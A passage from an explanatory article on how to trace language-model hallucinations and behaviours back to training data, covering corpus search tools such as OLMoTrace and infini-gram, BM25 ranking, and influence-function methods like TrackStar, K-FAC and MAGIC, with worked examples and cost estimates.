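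They then trained the model on C4 after replacing some of the training sequences with random tokens. With 15% noise, a billion-parameter model needed up to 49% less real text to match the final loss of a normally trained one. The first stage, on synthetic sequences, took only 65 million tokens. Starting with random tokens instead had almost no effect, and starting with extra C4 text helped only slightly, so the patterns in the synthetic sequences seem to matter.

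During later training, the prepared models gradually learned to pay less attention to noisy tokens when processing other noisy tokens. The method also helped on naturally messy web pages, more than it did on cleaner ones. But there is no obvious reason for it to reduce copied errors, because a false sentence has the same grammar and structure as a true one. A model that has learned to ignore patternless text would still learn from false sentences.

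Labelling text with its source might work better against copied errors. Developers could put the website's name before each document during training, so the model could learn that a joke site and a medical journal publish different claims. They could then put the journal's name before a question. This would keep rare pages in the corpus but wouldn't add missing facts. It would also help only when false claims are concentrated in particular sources. The uncorrected errors Gracia found were in official texts of EU law, so a source label would make them look more trustworthy.

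### A test with invented people

None of these repairs removes false statements while leaving the rest of the corpus unchanged. A team could isolate that change by adding invented people to an ordinary corpus, since nothing else in it would mention their birthdays. Each person in the first group would have 50 true statements of their birthday. Each person in the second would have 50 true statements plus 50 that all give the same wrong date. Those in the third would have one true statement, and those in the fourth would appear without a birthday.

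The team would train three base models from scratch: one on this corpus, one after deleting the false statements, and one after repeating each single true statement 50 times. It would fill any gaps with ordinary text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. It would then ask each model for all the birthdays before any post-training, so that grading could not affect the answers.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
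|---|---|
| Models give the planted wrong dates, and stop when the team deletes them | Models copy errors |
| Models get birthdays with one statement wrong, and learn them after repetition | Rare facts are hard to learn |
| Models keep inventing birthdays for the fourth group in every version | Pretraining causes errors even with clean text |

All three results would probably occur to some extent, so the team should also vary the numbers to find out how many true statements are needed to outweigh 50 false ones, and how many repetitions a model needs to learn a birthday. A fourth version of the corpus, passed through a strict quality filter, would also be useful. If the filter removed true and false statements equally often, the models would repeat about as many wrong dates as before and learn fewer correct ones.

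## Tracing an output by searching the corpus for the same words

Training new models to find out why an old one made a mistake is slow and expensive. When the corpus is open, searching it for the words the model wrote is much quicker. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to do this. After an OLMo model answers a question, the user presses a button. A few seconds later, the tool highlights parts of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them.

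Whole answers rarely appear in the corpus, so the tool searches for pieces of them. A 450-token answer contains about 100,000 pieces, and scanning all 4.6 trillion tokens of the corpus once for each piece would be infeasible.

### Finding the longest matches

OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is all the text from a given word onwards, and the array lists every suffix in a corpus in alphabetical order. To save space, it stores only the position where each suffix starts.

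Suppose a corpus consists of two documents, "The bridge opened in June" and "The museum opened in May". If we ignore capitalization and each ending stops where its document does, the list has ten rows.

| Row | Ending |
|---|---|
| 1 | bridge opened in June |
| 2 | in June |
| 3 | in May |
| 4 | June |
| 5 | May |
| 6 | museum opened in May |
| 7 | opened in June |
| 8 | opened in May |
| 9 | the bridge opened in June |
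| 10 | the museum opened in May |

Suppose a model writes "the museum opened in June", which is false. The program looks up the whole sentence in the sorted list. It isn't there, but it would fall between rows 9 and 10. Row 9 shares its first word and row 10 shares its first four, so the longest match starting from "the" is "the museum opened in". No other row can share more, because all endings that begin with the same words form one block in the list, and the model's sentence would fall inside that block or at its edge. The program can therefore find the longest match with one lookup and a comparison with the two neighbouring rows.

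The program does the same from each of the other words in the model's sentence.

| Text looked up | Longest match |
|---|---|
| the museum opened in June | the museum opened in |
| museum opened in June | museum opened in |
| opened in June | opened in June |
| in June | in June |
| June | June |

It then drops every match that is part of a longer one, which leaves "the museum opened in" and "opened in June". Both phrases come from true sentences, although the model's sentence is false.

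The real tool works with tokens instead of words. It also rejects matches that run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.

To look up a piece of text, the tool checks the middle of the array, keeps the half that could contain a match, and repeats this about 40 times. Each step takes two disk reads, one to get a text position from the array and one to read the text at that position. The team split the index into 12 parts, so a lookup takes 960 reads. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by the tool's lead developer, estimates that looking up every possible piece of a 450-token answer would take 97 million reads, or about 20 minutes. An earlier method skipped any piece that contained a shorter piece already known to be missing. It needed 900 lookups but had to make them one after another, which took 18 seconds.

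One lookup per starting token requires 432,000 reads in total, and the lookups can run at the same time. At 80,000 reads per second, this should take 5.4 seconds. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 4.46 seconds, including fetching the matching documents, on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens.

The index comes from infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. According to *Infini-gram* (2024), the index takes up 7 bytes per token, and a single 80-core machine can index 1.4 trillion tokens in under three days. A company could therefore index its own corpus at a small fraction of the cost of training on it.

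### Choosing matches and ranking documents

Many of the matches are ordinary phrases that could appear anywhere. To find the more interesting ones, OLMoTrace scores each matching span by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens:

$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_i p(w_i)$$

Here $p(w_i)$ is the fraction of tokens in the training data that are $w_i$. A span scores low if it is long, contains rare tokens, or both. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, so it keeps 23 spans for a 450-token answer.

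For example, five common tokens that each make up one in 50 tokens in the corpus would score about 3 in a billion. Three rare tokens that each make up one in 100,000 would score about three million times lower, so the tool would pick them over the longer span. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

The tool fetches up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more. It then puts them in order with BM25, a standard keyword search score that ranks documents by the rare words they share with a query:

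$$\text{BM25}(D) = \sum_{w \in Q} \text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,D)\,(k+1)}{f(w,D) + k\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

$Q$ contains the words of the user's question and the model's answer, and $f(w,D)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in document $D$. The weight $\text{idf}(w)$ is larger for words that occur in fewer of the fetched documents. $|D|$ is the document's length, avg is the average document length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. Each further occurrence of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and a longer document needs more occurrences to get the same score.

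Without this ranking, users could easily misread the results. In an example from *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, a model writes that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", and the search finds those words in a document about someone else. BM25 should rank pages about Dion higher. People found its rankings about as relevant as those from neural networks, which need more expensive hardware.

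But BM25 only reorders documents that already contain a matching span, so the search misses any page about Dion's charity work that uses different words.

Liu and colleagues tested the ranking by having the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations scored for relevance from 0 to 3. A score of 1 means the document covers a broader topic, and a 2 means it covers the right topic in a slightly different context.

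| Version (Liu and colleagues) | Judge | First document | First five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

In the final version, 63% of the documents shown first and 55% of those in the first five scored at least 2, so nearly half of the first five are not really about the right topic. These percentages may be slightly too high, because the team used GPT-4o's scores to choose the final settings and no person scored the final version.

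### Which models and corpora it covers

*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) announced OLMoTrace for three models: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. The tool searches the data from all their training stages, including post-training. Ai2 added it to *Olmo 3* in November 2025. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced Olmicro, a set of five small models for studying how abilities develop during training, but the announcement doesn't mention OLMoTrace.

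People can also search some corpora directly. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists the training data of the three original models and several widely used open corpora, including C4, the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma 1.7. It doesn't list Olmo 3's data. infini-gram's *Python Package* lets a team download an index or build one from its own data. The largest index takes up 33 terabytes and would cost roughly $3,000 to download at the listed price of about $0.09 per gigabyte.

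The method would work for any model, but only someone with the training data can use it. For most commercial models, only the developer has that data.

### What a match shows

In the most convincing case so far, OLMo 2 13B's answers gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in post-training examples. The team then removed text giving cutoff dates from the 32B model's post-training data.

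Copying is by far the most likely explanation, because the date is specific and wrong for this model, and the model learned to answer questions from these examples. Searching only the pretraining corpus would have missed them. Liu doesn't report whether the 32B model stopped giving the date, which would have been a useful check.

Liu told the news site GeekWire that some documents contained false statements that "ended up misleading the model". This claim goes further than the paper, which warns against treating the retrieved documents as causes. In the same article, Hanna Hajishirzi, another of the tool's developers, said, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", but added that the connection made sense intuitively.

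A match shows that the model could have learned those words from the training data. The matching documents caused the output only if the model would have answered differently without them, which a search can't show. If 5,000 documents contain the same false sentence, removing any one of them probably wouldn't change the output, even if the model learned the sentence from all of them together.

A match can easily mislead when the output is arithmetic. Ai2's researchers found the sum 36+59, with its answer, several times in their training data. They suggested that a model might just repeat the answer, although Anthropic had traced the same sum to a more complex process in its own model, Claude. But there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a corpus of trillions of tokens probably contains most of their sums. A model would answer 95 whether it added the numbers or had memorized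 the answer, so the match doesn't show which it did. Testing the model on sums that don't appear in the corpus would help distinguish the two. The match is also weak evidence about Claude, which learned from different data.

Matches are better evidence when the words are unusual. If a model gives an odd wrong date and only a few pages contain it, all about the same event, those pages are good candidates for the source. A match for a common phrase such as "is one of the most important" is very weak evidence.

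### False answers without a source

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 32B Think to write his conference biography. The model wrote that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic, neither of which is true. When he traced the answer with OLMoTrace, the matches included "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about a man called Matt Hall. None of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison.

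These documents may well have taught the model how people write biographies, but they don't explain why it chose those two companies, and there may be no document that does. If the corpus says little about Willison's career, the model may have filled the gap with companies that are plausible for someone in his field. In that case the fault is missing text, which a search of the corpus can't find.

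However, an empty or irrelevant list doesn't prove that the corpus lacks the fact. OLMoTrace shows matches for only a few spans, and a page may state the right or wrong employer in different words. Searching directly for the person's name near a company's name would be more informative, and infini-gram supports this, by default for phrases within 100 tokens of each other. If the search finds the correct employer, missing text is no longer a good explanation. If it finds the wrong one, the model may have copied an error.

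Even these searches can miss matches. When a phrase occurs more than 50,000 times, infini-gram checks only a sample, so a search for "birds" and "oil" together might return zero results, according to its documentation. Searching for a rare name is safer than searching for two common words.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that a model can complete a passage word for word even when the usual test, a search for shared word sequences, doesn't find the passage in its training data. The model may have learned the passage from near-copies that the search didn't count. Such searches can miss paraphrases, translations and even changes of capital letters. Comparing the meanings of texts would catch more of these, but it takes too much computation for trillions of tokens.

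### Finding the right fact as well as the right topic

A document can be on the right topic without supporting the model's answer. On the relevance scale Liu and colleagues used, a page about a museum's opening could score 3 even if its date differed from the model's.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether search can find the document that supports an answer. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist. They also made rewrites that kept the facts, and "anti-documents" that kept the topic, the name and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer certain questions.

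They then continued pretraining nine open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on this collection. The models didn't see the questions during training. Afterwards, each model answered questions about the articles, and various methods ranked the documents by how likely they were to support its answer. A method succeeded if its first ten results included the original article or a faithful rewrite.

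Eleven of the methods used ordinary text similarity. The researchers also trained their own ranker to score the true source above the anti-documents, using the texts and the model's internal activity. They trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

| How the question was asked (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
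| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The column for text search reports the best of the eleven methods separately for each model and type of question, so someone who had to choose one method in advance would do worse. For plain questions, the best text search found the source of only 43.1% of answers from Qwen3-8B and 33.3% from Llama-3.1-8B.

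Including the question in the search helped a lot. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best result using only the answer was 4.3%, presumably because many answers were too short to identify an article. OLMoTrace also uses the question when it ranks documents, but its first step searches only for words from the answer.

MinHash, a method that compares documents by their overlapping word sequences, found the source at most 0.1% of the time on these two models, which is no better than picking documents at random. But MinHash is meant for comparing texts of similar length. If an answer has ten word sequences and all ten occur among an article's 500, the overlap is still only 2%. Infini-gram would find a short phrase anywhere in a long document, so MinHash's failure is weak evidence about how well infini-gram would do. The experiment didn't test infini-gram or BM25.

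The scoring also makes this a weaker test of whether a method can tell facts from topics than the use of anti-documents suggests. A method succeeds if the true source is anywhere in the first ten results, even if an anti-document ranks above it. A person checking the list would then have to read the documents to find which one contains the fact. Scoring only the first result would be stricter, and the trained ranker also beat every text search on that measure for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

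Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier caution that a high rank doesn't prove a document caused the answer. The ranker would also be hard to use on an ordinary corpus. The researchers trained it on thousands of questions whose source documents they knew because they had created them. A team working with web text would first have to find such examples, and its ranker would have to pick the right document from billions instead of a few thousand.

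## Tracing an output by estimating which documents shaped the model

The direct way to find out whether a document caused an output is to retrain the model without that document and compare the outputs. Doing this for every document in a corpus would take billions of training runs. Influence functions use the finished model to estimate the result of each run without retraining.

### Removing one document on paper

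*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives a full derivation, which starts from the fact that training lowers the average loss until no small change to the parameters lowers it further. Each document has a gradient, a list of numbers that show how much its loss changes when each parameter increases slightly. At the end of training, these gradients add up to zero.

Without one of the documents, the rest no longer add up to zero, so the parameters shift until they do. The size of the shift depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. The effect on the output then depends on the gradient of the output's own loss. Putting these steps together gives

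$$\text{influence}(z, q) = \frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $z$ is the document, $q$ is the output, and $n$ is the number of training documents. $g_z$ and $g_q$ are the gradients of the model's loss on the document and on the output. $H$ is the curvature matrix, the second derivatives of the average loss, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The symbol $\top$ means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum the results. A positive result means removing the document would raise the loss on the output, so the document made the output more likely.

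Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and always predicts that number. Its loss on an example $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. We train it on 100 examples that average 5, so training ends at $\theta = 5$. We then estimate how much one of those examples, a 9, helped it predict a 6. The gradient is 5 − 9 = −4 for the 9 and 5 − 6 = −1 for the 6, and the curvature is 1, so the formula gives (−1)(−4)/100 = 0.04. If we remove the 9 and retrain, $\theta$ falls to 4.96 and the loss on the 6 rises by 0.041, which is very close to the estimate.

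With more than one parameter, curvature can change which documents rank as most influential. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the output's gradient is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (4, 0) and document B has (0, 2). Ignoring curvature, A scores 4 and B scores 2. But suppose the average loss has a curvature of 8 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Moving the first parameter then raises the loss on the rest of the corpus more sharply, so a single document shifts it less. Dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 0.5 and leaves B's at 2, so B ranks as more influential.

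For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curvature matrix would have about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

### Scaling up to 160 billion tokens

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a method called TrackStar and used it on an 8-billion-parameter model. They had trained the model on C4, which came to 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, and TrackStar scored every passage. It processes each gradient as follows:

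$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{g_z}{\sqrt{V}}$$

$V$ is an estimate of the typical squared gradient for each parameter, which the training program already stores. Dividing the gradient by the square root of $V$ stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. $P$ is a fixed random matrix that compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. Random compression roughly preserves how similar two gradients are, so the program can compute each passage's compressed gradient once and reuse it for every question.

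$R$ is a small approximation of the curvature matrix, estimated from the compressed gradients of both the training passages and the test questions. The questions share stock wording such as "is located in the following country", and without their gradients in the estimate, many passages would score well just for resembling that wording. TrackStar weights the two sets of gradients so that about 1,000 directions common to the questions contribute less to the score.

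Finally, TrackStar scales every processed gradient to length 1, so the score measures only whether two gradients point the same way. Without this step, long irrelevant passages tend to rank highest because their gradients are large.

The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes. At 7 bytes per token, an infini-gram index of the same text would need only about 1.1.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that move the model

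Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in. For each fact, several methods picked ten passages from C4. A language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method (Chang and colleagues) | Facts with a passage stating them in the first ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
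|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Gradients, not scaled to length 1 | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradients, scaled to length 1 | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

TrackStar is better than BM25 at finding passages that change the model's prediction, but worse at finding passages that state the fact. Those are easy for BM25 to find because they usually contain the same names as the question. TrackStar's passages often help the model guess the answer. When the model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. It doesn't mention the death, but it may strengthen an association between the name and Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam.

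Part of the difference may come from the test. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, an extra training step on that passage at the end may have little effect, even though the passage was the original source. The extra step also moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, which is close to what TrackStar measures, so the test probably favours some gradient methods, though not all, since the unscaled gradients did very badly.

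Passages can contribute to hallucinations by encouraging a guess, even if they don't state the wrong answer. Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar's first ten passages included one that stated the model's answer, but many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was usually guessing from partial information. That fits the view that missing and rare facts cause most such errors. But TrackStar finds a passage that states the fact for only about half of the correct facts, so it may also have missed passages that stated the model's wrong answers.

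Results from small tests can be very misleading. An older gradient method, TRAK, scored 0.401 when it had to find the right sentence among about 300 distractors, and 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. (The score averages one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence.)

### Removing the data first and then looking for it

None of this shows whether the influential passages are the ones the model needed, so Sindlinger and colleagues tested that. They removed all the sentences with a particular property from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the rest. If the first model learned the property and the second didn't, the removed sentences must have taught it. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the first model, would find those sentences.

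They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, they removed four constructions and tested the models on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For facts, they used a set of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and tested only those whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the corpus. The model had to pick the right answer from up to 60 candidates, with each fact worded in three ways.

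They compared GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC. GradSim compares compressed gradients and ignores curvature. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices. The researchers used each method to rank a sample of 5 million sentences by how much more each sentence supported the correct version than the incorrect one. For facts, they added the removed sentences to this sample.

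| Property removed (Sindlinger and colleagues, largest models) | Accuracy with → without it | Removed sentences in the top ten, best method |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% → 91.3% | 86% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% → 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Questions like "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% → 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and so on | 75.0% → 49.9% | 30% |
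| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% → 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% → 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the grammar pairs, so removing the sentences erased what three of the four models had learned. Accuracy on the first construction barely fell, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

For facts, finding 26% is far better than chance, since the relevant sentences are a tiny part of a pool of 5 million. But most of the top ten sentences still wouldn't contain the fact. K-FAC was the best method for all four constructions, TrackStar was slightly better for facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout.

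Most of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the question. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. "The boy hurt his knee" could similarly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". About 22% of the sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling gradients to length 1 stops long passages from dominating, but it seems to favour short ones. Sindlinger and colleagues blame this scaling for the fragments, because it gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

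BM25 found the removed sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", and matched the best influence method for questions. It did worse on facts, but the comparison was unfair. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so ranking by the difference made BM25 search for "France" and ignore "Paris". BM25 did much better when it used only the correct sentence. Someone tracing a real error often has no matching correct sentence. Without one, influence functions worked about as well for facts, but not for "himself" or "anymore".

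Deleting documents that state a fact may not stop a model from getting it right. By the reported percentages, the model trained on the general corpus had learned about 113 of 601 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find containing both names in a fact, and many that contained only one, yet the new model failed on only 52 of the 113. It may have guessed the others from similar names or related facts, which is easier with a list of candidates. Some sentences may also have used names the filter didn't recognise.

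The test used small models, one architecture and one training run per setting. It also included only facts that the model lost after the removal. Those facts are presumably the easiest to trace, because the answers depended on particular sentences.

### Scoring words instead of documents

An influence score for a whole document can hide the part that matters. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small model less toxic. Penalising particular tokens worked far better than deleting the top-ranked documents, which did little.

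The documents ranked badly partly because high scores often came from punctuation and words like "the", which occur in toxic and harmless text alike. Coalson and colleagues therefore computed an average gradient for toxic completions and another for harmless ones, and scored each token by the difference:

$$S_{ij} = (\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1} g_{ij}$$

$g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the loss on token $j$ of document $i$. This works because a document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Starting with documents that had many tokens in the top 1% of scores, they selected those tokens and the token on either side of each, stopping at 2% of the corpus. During training, they penalised the model for predicting the selected tokens and rewarded it as usual for predicting the others.

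In the table, a prompt counts as toxic if at least one of the model's 25 completions was toxic.

| Model (Coalson and colleagues) | Toxic prompts, normal training | After deleting documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | With token penalties | Perplexity, normal → penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 25.8 → 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5% | 33.4% | 8.5% | 20.8 → 21.9 |
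| Pythia-1B | 59.1% | 35.7% | 6.5% | 18.7 → 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 17.8 → 23.0 |

The method greatly reduces toxicity, but it reduces fluency more in the bigger models than in the smallest. Perplexity rose by 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama, about as much as when the researchers deleted half the documents from the smallest model's corpus (21%). They suspect that a billion tokens was too little training data for the larger models. Applying the penalties in extra training after pretraining barely harmed fluency.

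The experiment both scored tokens instead of documents and penalised them instead of deleting them. Coalson and colleagues think deleting tokens isn't enough, because a model can still learn from the toxic text that remains. The penalty may therefore have contributed more to the result than the token scores did. An ordinary toxicity classifier was also better than the influence scores at choosing which documents to delete, although the same classifier judged the results, which gave it an advantage.

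### Groups of documents

Another response to unreliable document scores is to average them over many similar documents. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted Olmo 3's web pages and PDFs by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups such as "literature, customer support". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, about 5.7 million in all, and used TrackStar to score them against four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and the other three cover science reasoning, science knowledge and social science knowledge.

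SocialIQA depended on different groups from the other three tests. Across the 576 groups, its scores correlated only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other tests, which correlated 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The most helpful group for SocialIQA, "literature, customer support", scored 16 standard deviations above average on that test but below average on the other three.

To test these scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, extra training that makes a model worse at chosen documents. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a summary of the study, they had the model unlearn the 200 highest-scoring documents on a topic and compared the damage with the effect of unlearning 1,000 random documents on the same topic. A later version of the paper, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), gives the results.

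| Test | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning high-scoring documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science knowledge | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly picked out important documents for one of the four tests. For science reasoning, random documents mattered slightly more than the ones the scores picked out. An updated abstract listed by MATS, a research training programme, reports that the unlearning result held for two other open models but that the map of helpful groups differed between corpora. A team therefore can't use Olmo 3's map for its own model.

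The map shows how helpful the average document in each group is, not how much the model learned from the group as a whole. The largest group in the corpus has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so a group with a modest average score could easily have contributed more in total than one with an extreme score.

Adding up the scores within a group wouldn't solve this because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, the sum doesn't equal the effect of removing the group. When many pages repeat the same error, each could score near zero, although removing them all might correct the answer.

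The scores may also depend on the format of an answer as well as its content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared gradients for seven answer formats in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Answers in similar formats had similar gradients, even when the tasks were different. When the same task had answers in very different formats, the similarity was near zero. The formats that helped SocialIQA most were customer support, FAQs and question-and-answer forums, so its unusual profile may partly reflect how its questions are written. Someone tracing a wrong date might therefore get documents with short answers instead of documents about the date.

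### Does the formula hold for real networks?

The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss. Developers rarely train language models that far, and the formula makes little sense if the loss curves downwards in some directions, as it can in a neural network. Researchers usually address this by adding a small constant to the curvature, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the result no longer estimates the effect of removing a document.

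The usual reply is that an approximation can be useful even if its assumptions are false, so it should be judged against real retraining. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bergson* for an open-source library of attribution methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and compared the predicted and actual effects of changing the training data, measured on 50 test passages.

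| Method (Quirke and colleagues) | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The entire training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several saved versions of the model | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through every step of training, instead of using the formula, to calculate how each example affected the result. Its near-perfect score shows that the effects of individual examples are predictable, at least in a small fine-tuning run, and that the weaker methods lose most of this information. TrackStar can still be useful with a correlation of 0.18, because this test evaluates the scores of all examples, while someone tracing an output only needs the top few. But small differences between TrackStar's scores aren't strong evidence that one example mattered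 more than another.

Even an exact measurement of how removing a document changes the model may apply to only one training run, because the result can depend on the random starting point and the order of the data. Averaging over several runs helps but takes several times as much compute.

In practice, removing highly ranked examples often doesn't have the predicted effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that seemed to encourage or discourage declining, then retrained four models with 2.5% of the data either deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

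Luo and colleagues then rewrote the answers to the same questions. The models declined to answer more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they weren't. Both effects were larger than with randomly chosen questions, so the scores identify examples worth changing. This only partly defends the scores, though, because the formula predicts the effect of giving an example more or less weight, and those predictions failed.

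Deletion can work when the scores are more accurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that helped it most on a biosecurity test. Training without those tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. This suggests that deletion failed elsewhere at least partly because the scores were poor approximations. But fine-tuning on one subject is much easier to trace than pretraining on the whole web.

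### What it costs

Unlike a keyword search, influence functions need the model's parameters as well as its training data. MAGIC and SOURCE also need records saved during training, which developers rarely publish. On a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson can compare plain gradients for models of up to 72 billion parameters and run EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion. Developers can save gradients while training a model, which Quirke and colleagues estimate makes training 17% slower.

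| Work | Amount of text | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with a 1-billion-parameter model (Coalson and colleagues) | 1 billion tokens | 145 |
| Same, with a faster program and a 160-million-parameter model | 1 billion tokens | 7.5 |
| Repeating all the removal experiments, including training (Sindlinger and colleagues) | Up to 5.6 billion tokens per model | about 730 |
| The whole study of 576 groups (Matlin and colleagues) | 10.5 billion tokens scored | about 37,000 |

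At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, scoring the sample in the last row would cost about $110,000, and that sample is under 1% of the documents. Scoring all 4.6 trillion tokens in OLMo 2 32B's training data would take about 35,000 GPU-hours, even at the table's lowest figure for GPU-hours per token.

The lowest rate depends on using a small model to score documents for a larger one. Coalson and colleagues found that this worked well for toxicity, which even tiny models learn. It may not work for rare facts, because a small model that never learned a fact can't be used to trace where a larger one learned it.

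A team could save much more by using BM25 to pick a few thousand documents and scoring only those, but it would miss documents that share few words with the output.

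## How a quality team can find the likely origin of a behaviour

Before searching the training data, a team should check that the mistake recurs and that nothing added after pretraining explains it. These checks take far less work than scoring documents. A team that starts with the search will nearly always find something suspicious, because a corpus of trillions of words contains text resembling almost any mistake.

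### The working order

The team first tries to reproduce the fault with the same input, model version and settings, perhaps 20 times in fresh conversations. Models choose words partly at random, so one bad answer may be a fluke. If the model gives the same wrong date every time, it may have learned that date somewhere, but it is probably guessing if the date keeps changing, as Kalai's birthday did.

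The team then measures how often the fault occurs for different accents, countries, languages, writing styles and model versions, changing one of these at a time. It can take some questions from *Location Not Found* (2026), which has templates whose answers depend on the country, such as how many public holidays there are and when the fiscal year starts. Language can matter as much as country. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023), an early GPT model listed Valentine's Day among the public holidays when asked in Chinese. A fault that first appears in one model version probably comes from something the developers changed in that version.

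Next, the team checks the parts of the product around the model. It repeats the test without the product's standing instructions and searches the logs for any documents that a search tool added to the prompt. If one of those documents contains the wrong date, the model may have repeated it, and the pretraining corpus is no longer the obvious source of the error.

### Comparing with the base model

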